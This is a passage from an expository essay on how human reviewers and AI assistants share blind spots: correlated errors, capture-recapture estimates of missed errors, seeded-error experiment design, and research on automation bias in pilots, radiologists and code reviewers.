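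If she knew exactly how good the AI was, she could benefit from any information in its forecasts that her own lacked. Without that knowledge, she can still be sure of improving if the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If they are positively correlated, she can be sure only when

shared error < minimum tracking × noise share

Here shared error is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, and minimum tracking is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The noise share is the fraction of the variance in her own forecasts that is error. If minimum tracking is 0.5 and the noise share is 20%, shared error has to stay below 0.1. A better forecaster has a smaller noise share and so faces a stricter limit. She can learn only from the part of the AI's forecast she could not have predicted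 from her own forecast, and when she and the AI share errors, that part may not point towards the truth.

The basic version of the result assumes normally distributed errors, but Byun and Wilder show that negatively related errors also guarantee an improvement under weaker assumptions. If the condition fails, the AI can still be useful, but the person can't be sure of benefiting until she has learned more about its track record.

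Byun and Wilder then checked real forecasts from people and from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The errors of people and models correlated at 0.963 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and at 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench probably comes from unlikely events that nobody could have foreseen, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when one happens.

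The researchers also used prompts to try to make the models' errors differ more from human errors, for example by telling a model to argue against the obvious view or to correct likely human mistakes. The correlation between model and human errors turned negative in only one of 12 cases, falling to −0.338 with contrarian prompting on the social science experiments. In that case, combining the forecasts reduced the squared error to 0.00490, from 0.00524, the best achievable from the human forecasts alone. On ForecastBench, the contrarian prompt roughly halved the correlation, but the combined forecasts were hardly better than recalibrated human ones. These results give little reason to expect that such prompts will be enough, though newer models may behave differently.

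### What teams have achieved in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. When the final verdict is always either the person's or the AI's, a team that scores below the AI alone must have overruled it wrongly more often than correctly.

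Results were worse for decisions, where people chose from fixed options (−0.27), than for creative tasks such as producing text or images (+0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, as it came from only 34 results. Reviewing mostly involves making decisions, so the figure for decisions is the relevant one here.

Who was better at the task mattered even more. Teams gained 0.46 over the better party when people alone outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people. One study in the analysis tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. On bird photographs, unassisted people reached 81% and the team reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, unassisted people reached 55% and the team reached 69%, so the team would have done better by copying the AI. If the human and AI errors on the hotel reviews had been independent, an oracle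 that chose the correct answer whenever either party had it would have scored 88%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. If so, as AI systems become better at a task than their reviewers, it will be harder for the two together to judge better than either alone, even though that is when reviewers most need help.

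Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results allow the second comparison, and the shortfall drops to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so the researchers treat this as an idea to test.

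AI agents using OpenAI models did almost all the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis. An Anthropic model audited samples of the work, and the researchers checked some papers themselves. They point out that models from different families may still make similar errors.

### Is complementarity the right target?

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that complementarity is a poor measure on its own. One can assess it only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her. Because it is purely relative, two bad judges can achieve it and still judge badly together. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, so a person who always defers to it will be perfectly reliable without achieving complementarity.

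They also object that the usual definition ignores how large the gain is and what it takes to achieve. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a speaker-recognition tool nearly always agree, and the pair is only slightly better than either alone. Each extra round of checking takes up the examiner's scarce time and delays court cases. They therefore propose subtracting such burdens from the gain, at an exchange rate that the institution must state openly. They treat a record of complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside other evidence such as validation and monitoring. They advise regulators not to require complementarity.

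Most of this is right, but the example of the perfect AI ignores the reason for having a reviewer, which is that people do not know which of an AI's outputs are wrong. A reviewer who always defers provides no check on the AI. But *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that she still scores higher than she would alone if the AI is more accurate than she is. Jain and colleagues therefore propose complementarity as a goal for amplified oversight, and Shi and colleagues want researchers to measure gains over whichever of the human or the AI does better alone.

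Even this measure can undervalue a reviewer, because it counts all errors equally. In the table of 100 code changes, an engineer who overruled the assistant in every disagreement would lower the pair's accuracy from 80% to 70%. But if the 8 errors she corrected were missed bugs like the double charge, and the 18 she introduced were sound changes sent back for another look, the shop might well prefer the lower accuracy. The net figure also doesn't show how many of the assistant's errors she catches. She is right on 8 of the 20 changes that the assistant gets wrong, or 40%, which is the equivalent, for verdicts, of the conditional catch rate.

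## How can one measure what people miss when the assistant also misses it?

When neither the engineer nor the assistant notices the double charge, the review log shows an approved change like any other. Customers may report this bug to the shop, but other errors take months to surface or never do. A record of what the engineer and the assistant found leaves out every error they both missed.

Even a careful study can be unable to detect what people and their assistants both miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of papers that people and large language models (LLMs) had selected for a literature review. The researchers confirmed 316 papers as eligible. Seven of these appeared in only one set, always one that people had chosen, which suggests that people sometimes find papers the models miss. But the researchers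 could confirm a paper only if at least one of the four original workflows had put it forward, so their data could not include a paper that everyone had missed.

### Estimating unseen errors from the overlap

In 1975 the mathematician George Pólya suggested a way to estimate how many errors nobody has found, which Klazar (2025) examines in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Suppose a text contains *e* errors, and two proofreaders find shares *p* and *q* of them. Their lists then contain about *p* × *e* and *q* × *e* errors. If they work independently and their misses are unrelated, about *p* × *q* × *e* errors appear on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap leaves *e*. For a reviewer and an assistant, this gives

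total errors ≈ (human finds × assistant finds) ÷ common finds

Biologists know this as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate and use it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small. The general method is called capture–recapture after this procedure.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, set out the same calculation as a table with one unknown cell. In the running example, where the reviewer finds 60 errors alone and the assistant finds 80, the table looks like this:

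| | Assistant finds it | Assistant misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds it | 56 | 4 |
| Reviewer misses it | 24 | unknown |

If their misses were independent, the unknown cell would be 4 × 24 ÷ 56, or about 2. The formula therefore puts the total at 60 × 80 ÷ 56, or about 86 errors, of which the two have already found 84. There are actually 100 errors, so 16 remain unseen. The overlap is large because both find the same easy errors, and this makes it look as if few are left. With independent misses, the lists would have shared only 48 errors, and the formula would have given exactly 100.

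The estimate gets worse if the reviewer has seen the assistant's comments. Suppose she accepts all 80 flags and finds 2 more errors herself. The formula then gives 82 × 80 ÷ 80, or 82 errors, all of them already found, although 18 others were missed. Whenever a reviewer accepts every correct flag, the formula estimates that no errors were missed.

El Emam and Laitenberger found in simulations that Chapman's version of the formula works best for two inspectors, and that using it to decide when to inspect again gives better results than never reinspecting. Chapman's version corrects for small numbers but not for dependence between inspectors, so it also gives about 86 in the running example. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies it to the overlap between two automatic classifiers and treats the result only as a diagnostic, because positive dependence makes the estimate too low.

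*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that the formula gives a minimum for the number of items both parties missed if their finds are positively dependent. In the paper's invented example, three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers and forward 200 to human experts, who accept 120. The overlaps imply that the AI reviewers missed at least 150 other acceptable papers, so they found at most 44% of all the acceptable papers. This would be a useful warning for a conference. For the online shop, the minimum is much less informative, because it is 2 unseen bugs when there are actually 16.

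Data from real inspections show the same bias. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested the method on inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. The researchers knew which defects the documents contained, partly because later stages of development had exposed them. The typical estimate was too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, whereas an engineer and her assistant are only two.

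More sources can help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three for estimating cases of a disease, because researchers need a third to assess whether the other two depend on each other. In France they often do, since the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis may also report it elsewhere. But as Chang and Zhang point out, estimating how many items are missing from every source requires a further assumption, however many sources there are.

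### Checking a sample of unflagged work

An auditor can avoid such assumptions by judging a random sample of the items that nobody flagged. Chang and Zhang calculate that if experts read 192 of the 800 papers that the AI reviewers did not forward, they could estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence.

Errors in approved code are usually much rarer than acceptable papers in a pile of submissions. If the 16 unseen bugs were spread over 4,000 approved changes, the shop would have to review 250 of them again, on average, to reach one bug, and the auditor could still overlook it. The expert in Chang and Zhang can't make this kind of mistake, because they define an acceptable paper as one the expert would accept.

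### The four-cell design

Planting errors on purpose avoids both problems, because the experimenter already knows where they are. Mills proposed this for software in 1972, as Briand and colleagues recount. He added artificial defects to a program before testing and used the share that testers caught to estimate how many real defects remained. To study shared blind spots, a researcher also has to sort these seeded errors, or seeds, by whether the assistant catches them:

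1. Place known errors in realistic work, and include some work without seeds. Otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.
2. Run the assistant on all of it, save the output, and sort the seeds into those it flagged and those it missed.
3. Give the same items to assisted and unassisted reviewers at random. The assisted ones see the saved output, and nobody reviews the same item twice.
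4. Compare the reviewers' catch rates on flagged and missed seeds, with and without assistance.

With the rates from the running example, the results would be:

| | Seeds the assistant flagged | Seeds the assistant missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reviewers | 70% caught | 20% caught |
| Assisted reviewers | 100% caught | 10% caught |

The unassisted row shows shared difficulty. These reviewers have not seen the assistant's output, so the drop from 70% to 20% means that the seeds the assistant missed are harder for people too. The right-hand column shows induced dependence. Both groups reviewed the same seeds and were assigned at random, so seeing the output must have caused the drop from 20% to 10%. If the catch rate had risen instead, the assistant would have helped people look where it is weak, as GitHub hopes. The assisted row alone gives only the 90-point gap, which is Strigini and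 colleagues' index *t* and mixes both effects with the benefit of correct flags.

Before sorting the seeded faults, the experimenter has to decide what counts as a flag. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku model at its high-effort setting approved 28 faulty patches, but it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Those 16 would have warned an engineer who read the comments, but not one who looked only at the verdict. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted a fault in how a function interpolated rates. All five AI reviews instead commented on an assumption about sorting and declared the code correct. A comment on the right function should therefore count as a flag only if it identifies the planted fault, and the same rule should apply to human reviewers' comments.

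Reviewers differ in skill, so it helps to have each one work with the assistant on some items and without it on others. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used this kind of rotation in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* to study how 32 software practitioners read code labelled as LLM-written. The researchers arranged four files in eight orders, so that the same code carried the label for some participants and not for others.

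### How many seeds it takes

The most important cells are those for the seeds the assistant missed, and a good assistant misses few. Suppose a researcher wants to know the reviewers' catch rate on these seeds to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If all judgements are independent,

judgements needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ 0.10²

where *p* is the catch rate. The number is highest when *p* is 0.5, at about 96. If the assistant misses a fifth of the seeds, the researcher has to plant about 480 to get 96 that it misses. With one seed per code change and 20 minutes per review, each group of reviewers would spend 160 hours on them, four-fifths of it on seeds that the assistant had caught.

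Both groups can review the same 480 seeds, but reliably measuring the difference between the groups takes more seeds. With 96 judgements per group, the drop from 20% to 10% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, as large as the drop itself. An 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 200 judgements per group, and so about 1,000 seeds. A dozen seeds provide very little information. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an audit initially found 10 of 12 planted defects, which gives a 95% interval of 55% to 95% for the detection rate.

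Real studies also reuse reviewers and seeds, so their judgements are not independent. A careful engineer does well on many seeds, and a hard seed defeats many engineers. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (judgements per cluster − 1) × correlation within a cluster

A cluster here is all the judgements by one engineer, or all the judgements of one seed. If each engineer judges 8 missed seeds and the correlation within an engineer is 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, so the researcher needs about 163 judgements instead of 96, from about 20 engineers, and about 816 seeds instead of 480. Reusing seeds can reduce precision even more. If 10 engineers all judge the same 10 missed seeds and the correlation within a seed is 0.3, their 100 judgements are only as precise as 27 independent ones, and the margin of error is 19 points.

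Some of the variation in difficulty between planted errors cancels out when assisted and unassisted reviewers judge the same errors, because an error that is hard to spot is hard for both groups. It does not cancel out when the researcher compares errors the assistant flagged with errors it missed. An estimate of shared difficulty therefore depends heavily on how many different errors the researcher planted, and adding reviewers can't make up for planting too few.

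Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how much clustering can matter. One AI review process found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24. If the attempts had been independent, the difference would have been statistically significant (*p* = 0.017). But each process made three attempts at each of eight cases, and correcting for this raised *p* to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts, accounted for clustering by treating each of its 145 injected errors as a cluster.

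### Planted errors in practice

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a test of how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, says that 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the replies before sending them. A digest by the medical reference service Epocrates reports that for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not correct it adequately, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

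No review assistant checked these drafts, so the study measures how well people catch a model's errors without one. It can't show which of the four errors an assistant would have missed. A researcher could run an assistant on the same drafts to find out, then show its comments to half of the physicians. But if the assistant missed one error, each half would provide only 10 judgements on it.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges scored a flawed clinical note below an otherwise identical note without the flaw. Eight judge designs did so in 79% to 94% of cases when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was missing content, where guessing would give 50%. The paper compares these results with the study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both kinds of error.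 People could therefore add something to an AI's review by catching missing content, though they would still miss most of it. Fox and colleagues call the comparison only indicative because the tasks and documents differ. The human figures also rest on just four errors.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the four-cell design. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs. They had 29 developers review the programs either unaided, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatic. Developers who saw ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor issues than unaided developers did, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones.

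Everyone who saw ChatGPT's reviews saw the same ones, so the first two groups can be compared on the planted issues that ChatGPT missed. The third group can't be used, because its supposed assistant missed nothing. The sample is also small for this comparison. The developers wrote 72 reviews, and if these were evenly spread across the groups, each group made about 96 judgements on planted issues. Only the judgements on issues that ChatGPT missed would count.

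Airports test operators during live work with threat image projection, in which software adds a fictional weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and the airport monitors whether the operator notices. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) explains that on 3D scanners, the software has to place the object where it does not pass through anything else in the bag and reproduce the distortions that the scanner creates around real objects. This method can measure how well operators detect threats they almost never encounter. To measure how often operators and detection software miss the same threats, an airport would also have to record which fictional threats the detection software flagged.

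### What can distort the results

Seeded errors may be easier to find than natural ones, an objection that Musa and colleagues raised to Mills's method, according to Briand and colleagues. Tufano and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by basing the issues they planted on a published classification of what code reviewers find, and by leaving out obvious bugs such as those that crash the program. The choice of bugs can decide the result. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, the share of AI reviews that caught a planted bug ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how much specialist knowledge the bug required.

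Omissions are especially hard to plant well. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 44% of attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Even when they used the notes that passed, the alarm thresholds they set for their AI judges did not carry over to real notes from commercial products.

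The best remedy is to also give reviewers uncorrected versions of work in which natural errors were later found. OpenAI used both inserted and natural bugs when it tested CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. Natural errors have their own bias, since the sample includes only those that someone eventually found. But if unassisted reviewers catch the two kinds at similar rates, there is less reason to worry about bias in either.

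Errors are also far more common in experiments than in ordinary review. In the study by Biro and colleagues, four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained one. In a British trial of a tool for breast screening, 60 of the 180 cases were cancers, a far higher share than in real screening. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), which reanalysed that trial, cites evidence that radiologists behave differently when disease is more common in the cases they read. A reviewer who finds an error in every fifth document has more reason to keep looking than one who finds an error once a month.

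The remedy is to spread the seeds thinly through ordinary work, as airports do with fictional bombs. This is slow, because at one seed per 50 changes, 480 seeds would take 24,000 changes. Unlike a fictional bomb, a planted payment bug could reach customers and harm them, so the shop would need to automatically block the release of any change that contains a seed.

Regular seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. The TIP paper reports that projection makes operators more vigilant, and *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) lists better detection through exposure to rare threats among the uses of projection. The measured catch rate therefore applies to reviewers who expect seeds, and it may fall if the seeding stops. This is not a problem for an organisation that intends to keep seeding. A researcher who wants to know how people behave without seeding could plant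 seeds at two rates and check whether the difference between assisted and unassisted reviewers changes.

People who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Even if both groups know, the extra care could cancel out the inattention that an assistant might cause, and the experiment would then underestimate induced dependence. Khojah and colleagues injected faults into their code to make the reviews realistic, but told participants that nobody would assess their performance. This probably made people behave more naturally, but the researchers did not score who found the faults. For a study of joint misses, it is better to have reviewers agree in advance that seeded faults may appear at some point during the year, and then plant them in everyday work without further notice.

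If researchers collect only seeded errors that the assistant missed, they also need to test people without the assistant, because those errors may be hard for anyone to find. Alberdi and colleagues found that the original breast-screening trial contained too few cancers that the tool had missed, so they assembled a new set of 30 cancers, of which it had missed 20. Twenty readers who saw the tool's output caught only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the tool had influenced them or the cancers were hard for anyone to detect, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the tool. They excluded six cancers that they concluded were probably undetectable on X-ray, and the readers without the tool did better on the remaining 24.

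Excluding those six cancers made sense for measuring the tool's influence, since no way of reading the images would have revealed them. But in everyday screening, both the reader and the tool miss such cancers, so an estimate of how many errors go undetected should include them.

Selection causes another problem if the assistant's output varies. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeat runs. If a researcher selects the seeds that an assistant missed and then runs the assistant again for the reviewers, it will probably flag some of them the second time, so the reviewers should see the saved output from the run that sorted the seeds. A set of seeds selected because one assistant missed them is also unfair for comparing that assistant with a rival, and the set becomes outdated when the assistant's next version arrives.

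It is better to write all the seeds before running any assistant and to keep every one. When a new assistant comes out, the researcher can then run it on the same seeds, sort them again and estimate shared difficulty from the unassisted reviewers' existing results, without recruiting anyone, as long as the seeds have not ended up in the assistant's training data. Measuring induced dependence still requires a new experiment, because it depends on how people respond to that assistant's comments.

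## Why would a reviewer stop finding errors that the assistant does not flag?

The four-cell experiment can show that people miss more errors when they see an assistant's output, but not why. The engineer who approved the double charge might never have opened the payment code, or she might have felt uneasy about the retry but moved on because the assistant had not commented on it. Research on pilots and radiologists offers several explanations, which differ in which errors they would lead a reviewer to miss.

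### The cockpit experiments

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised airliners fly simulated flights in which the pilots could make omission and commission errors. The researchers attributed both kinds of error to automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

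A false fire alarm produces commission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people also overlook more when an aid gives no warning, by comparing students who had an aid with students who did not, 80 in all. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the procedure. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button at certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red, which lasted ten seconds. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

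Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Even so, they did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and lost about 2 on the unannounced events and 4 on the wrong instructions.

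The conditional catch rate therefore fell from 97% to 59%. Shared difficulty can't explain this, because students without the aid caught nearly all of the same events. The experiment is therefore a clean test of induced dependence, but it differs from most reviewing, where people also find many of the assistant's misses hard. Reviewers can stop catching only the errors they would have caught alone, so good reviewers have more to lose. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on breast screening by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites a study of spelling and grammar checkers in which missed errors harmed skilled users' work more than that of less skilled users.

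On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it took responsibility off them tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44 among 39 people), but a correlation can't show whether the feeling or the misses came first. In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid failed more often also tended to make fewer errors, although she interprets this result the other way round in her text.

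In a follow-up experiment, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs used the aid. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the students who worked alone. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Teaching students about omission and commission errors cut the average number of commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59, but made no difference to omission errors.

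### Attention drawn elsewhere

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explains both in terms of attention. Researchers had usually studied the two separately. People become complacent when they have several tasks and their manual work competes for attention with the task the machine is handling. If this is right, people should make more omission errors when they are busy, and few when checking the machine is their only job.

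The student pilots were busy, since the joystick task never stopped. But students with the aid steered no better than the others and reported the same effort. If the aid freed any attention, some of it may have gone to reading the aid's messages.

Flags can also draw attention away from the rest of the same piece of work. If salient marks, like those *The message matters* describes in breast screening, or comments beside lines of code have this effect, reviewers should miss more errors in the unflagged parts of work that has flags elsewhere, but not in work with no flags. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers who saw ChatGPT's reviews concentrated on the places it pointed to. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that marks shown from the start may change how a radiologist searches, but that few studies have measured this. *The optimal use of computer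 aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people looking for rare targets in the laboratory missed fewer when they searched before seeing the marks, which fits this explanation.

Flags can also keep people alert. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-generated advertisements with the help of AI judges, and one reviewer's attention faded when the judges' findings were hidden. The judges had flagged 91% of the scenes in which reviewers said the product looked wrong. This is weak evidence that the reviewers followed the flags, because the judges flagged 70% of all scenes, and a good judge would flag the faulty ones anyway. In the scripts, the reviewers found most of the problems themselves.

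### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality in an image makes a person less likely to report a second. In the 1960s researchers called this "satisfaction of search", because they thought people stopped looking once the first find satisfied them. An assistant's flag might have the same effect. As an illustration rather than data, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a radiologist who confirms the lesion that an AI flagged, stops searching, and misses suspicious calcium deposits in the other breast.

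The term "satisfaction of search" has lasted better than its original explanation, that radiologists stop looking once they find one abnormality. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* describes the first real test of that explanation, which came about 30 years later. If it were right, radiologists should have finished sooner on chest X-rays with several abnormalities than on those with one, because they would come across an abnormality earlier. They spent just as long on both. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* concludes that the explanation is incorrect. But *Satisfaction of search*, an experiment that imitated medical image reading, did link missed second targets to ending the search early.

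Early stopping may therefore explain some of the errors that reviewers miss after the assistant does, but probably not all of them. An engineer who spends her usual twenty minutes on a code change where the assistant has left two good comments could still be more likely to overlook a third bug, so review time is not a reliable sign of how well she searched.

### When a missing flag is good evidence

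Alberdi and colleagues cautioned against the term "over-reliance", partly because trusting the tool may be sensible. Someone whose tool catches most problems but also raises many false alarms correctly learns that an unflagged area probably contains no problems. If she can't examine everything in detail, it makes sense to search less there. They call this "normative reliance".

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a missing flag should lower her suspicion. Let *s* be the assistant's sensitivity, the share of faulty items it flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of sound items it flags. Then

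odds of an error after no flag = odds before × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a piece of code is faulty. The assistant flags 80% of faulty pieces and 10% of sound ones. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 9, and if the assistant does not flag the code, they are multiplied by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. The chance of a fault falls to 2.4%, so she is right to worry much less.

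But the 80% is an average. Suppose that 80 of every 100 bugs are routine and the assistant catches 95% of them, while the other 20 involve timing, like the double charge, and it catches only 20% of those. It still catches 80 bugs in total (76 routine and 4 timing). Starting from the same 10% suspicion of a given kind of bug, the engineer should conclude:

| Kind of bug | Assistant's sensitivity | Chance of a bug after no flag |
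|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 0.6% |
| Average of all bugs | 80% | 2.4% |
| Timing | 20% | 9.0% |

For timing bugs, the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that the code is correct. If she applies the assistant's average miss rate to the payment code, she will think the code is nearly four times safer than it is. Her reasoning is sound on average, but it fails for timing bugs, which are only a fifth of all bugs but make up 16 of the 20 that the assistant misses.

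Real assistants can be this uneven. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than guessing at detecting content missing from clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, such as rewording the prompt and adding votes, changed how readily the judges flagged a problem but did not make the flags accurate enough to be useful. When *s* and *f* rise together like this, (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f*) stays close to 1, and a missing flag remains weak evidence.

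Experience may not correct the mistake. According to Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter, people trust and rely on a tool much less once they become aware of its errors. But an error that both the reviewer and the assistant miss lowers the reviewer's trust only if someone discovers it later.

The student pilots' reliance on the aid is harder to defend as rational. Their gauges were always right and always in view, and students without the aid monitored them without steering worse or reporting more effort. A glance took so little effort that even a small chance of an event the aid did not announce justified one. A radiologist has no perfect gauge to consult, and an engineer may need an hour to work out what happens when a payment times out, so both have better reasons to rely on the tool.

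### Noticing an error and dismissing it

A reviewer can also look in the right place, notice the problem, and decide that it is nothing. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that radiologists who see something ambiguous are reassured when the screening tool they studied has not marked it. The tool's approved label warned against this, because its makers intended the marks only to draw attention. Other researchers had nevertheless seen readers treat a missing mark as evidence that a patient did not need further tests. In reading experiments, people also judged unmarked cancers malignant less often when they used the tool.

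The tool can affect a reader's judgement before she sees its output. Working alone, she might recall a patient because of a doubtful shadow. If she knows she will see the tool's marks afterwards, she may provisionally decide against a recall and wait to see whether it marks the shadow. If it doesn't, her decision stands. She has broken no rule and never changed her mind because of the tool, but she now needs stronger evidence to recall a patient without a mark from it. Alberdi and colleagues call this a raised diagnostic threshold.

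They add that raising the threshold can also be reasonable. A screening programme can follow up only a limited number of patients, and the tool's marks lead to extra recalls, so readers may compensate by becoming stricter about unmarked features. Similarly, an engineer who has already asked a colleague to fix five things the assistant flagged may hesitate to add a vague worry of her own. Telling either to search more thoroughly would not help, because they have already found the problem.

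### Checking less because it costs time

Reviewers may also check less because they expect to find little. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a person should spend checking a draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−*V* ÷ κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find. Each further minute is therefore less likely to turn anything up than the one before. Suppose an error costs *R* minutes to repair now, or *c* minutes if it escapes. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate *q* is above a threshold:

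threshold = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

best checking time = κ × ln(*q* ÷ threshold)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error wastes 600, which gives a threshold of about 0.85%. In the Bayes calculation, the engineer starts with a 10% chance of a fault, so she should check for about 12 minutes, which would find 92% of faults. Once the assistant has passed the code, the chance falls to 2.4%, and she should check for only about 5 minutes, which would find 65%. She catches a much smaller share of unflagged faults even though she has made no mistake. In both cases, about 0.85% of the pieces she approves are still faulty, so for unflagged code the assistant's only benefit is the time she saves.

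The result is worse if the code has a 9% chance of a timing bug but she assumes the average of 2.4%. She still checks for 5 minutes, and a bug now escapes in 3.2% of pieces, even if timing bugs are no harder for her to find than others. Lijo's main prediction is that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse in this way.

Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, so the experiment does not measure how people behave. An Anthropic model checked financial briefs containing nine figures each, and its prompt stated the costs of checking and of missing an error. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the model looked up about seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only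 when it had not looked up such a line. But the model tended to check either everything or nothing, whereas the theory predicts gradual changes in effort.

People also seem to miss more errors when errors are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites a search experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. This drop occurred without an assistant, but a good assistant could cause the same problem by removing most errors, leaving few for the reviewer to find. The experiment does not show whether people choose to make less effort or become less ready to recognise a target.

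Beliefs about the tool seem to matter. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling people about the drawbacks of a screening tool reduced their dependence on it while preserving its benefits. This is hard to reconcile with Skitka's finding that training did not reduce omission errors. One possible explanation is that her students had to watch for brief events while steering, so knowing about the problem gave them no more time to look.

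### Extra work and lost practice

An assistant can harm performance even if the reviewer ignores its advice. Alberdi and colleagues point out that reading flags takes time, particularly if many are false, and that people under time pressure may not finish their own search. Reviewers can then do worse even where the tool is right. For example, a radiologist may dismiss a correct mark along with the obviously wrong ones around it.

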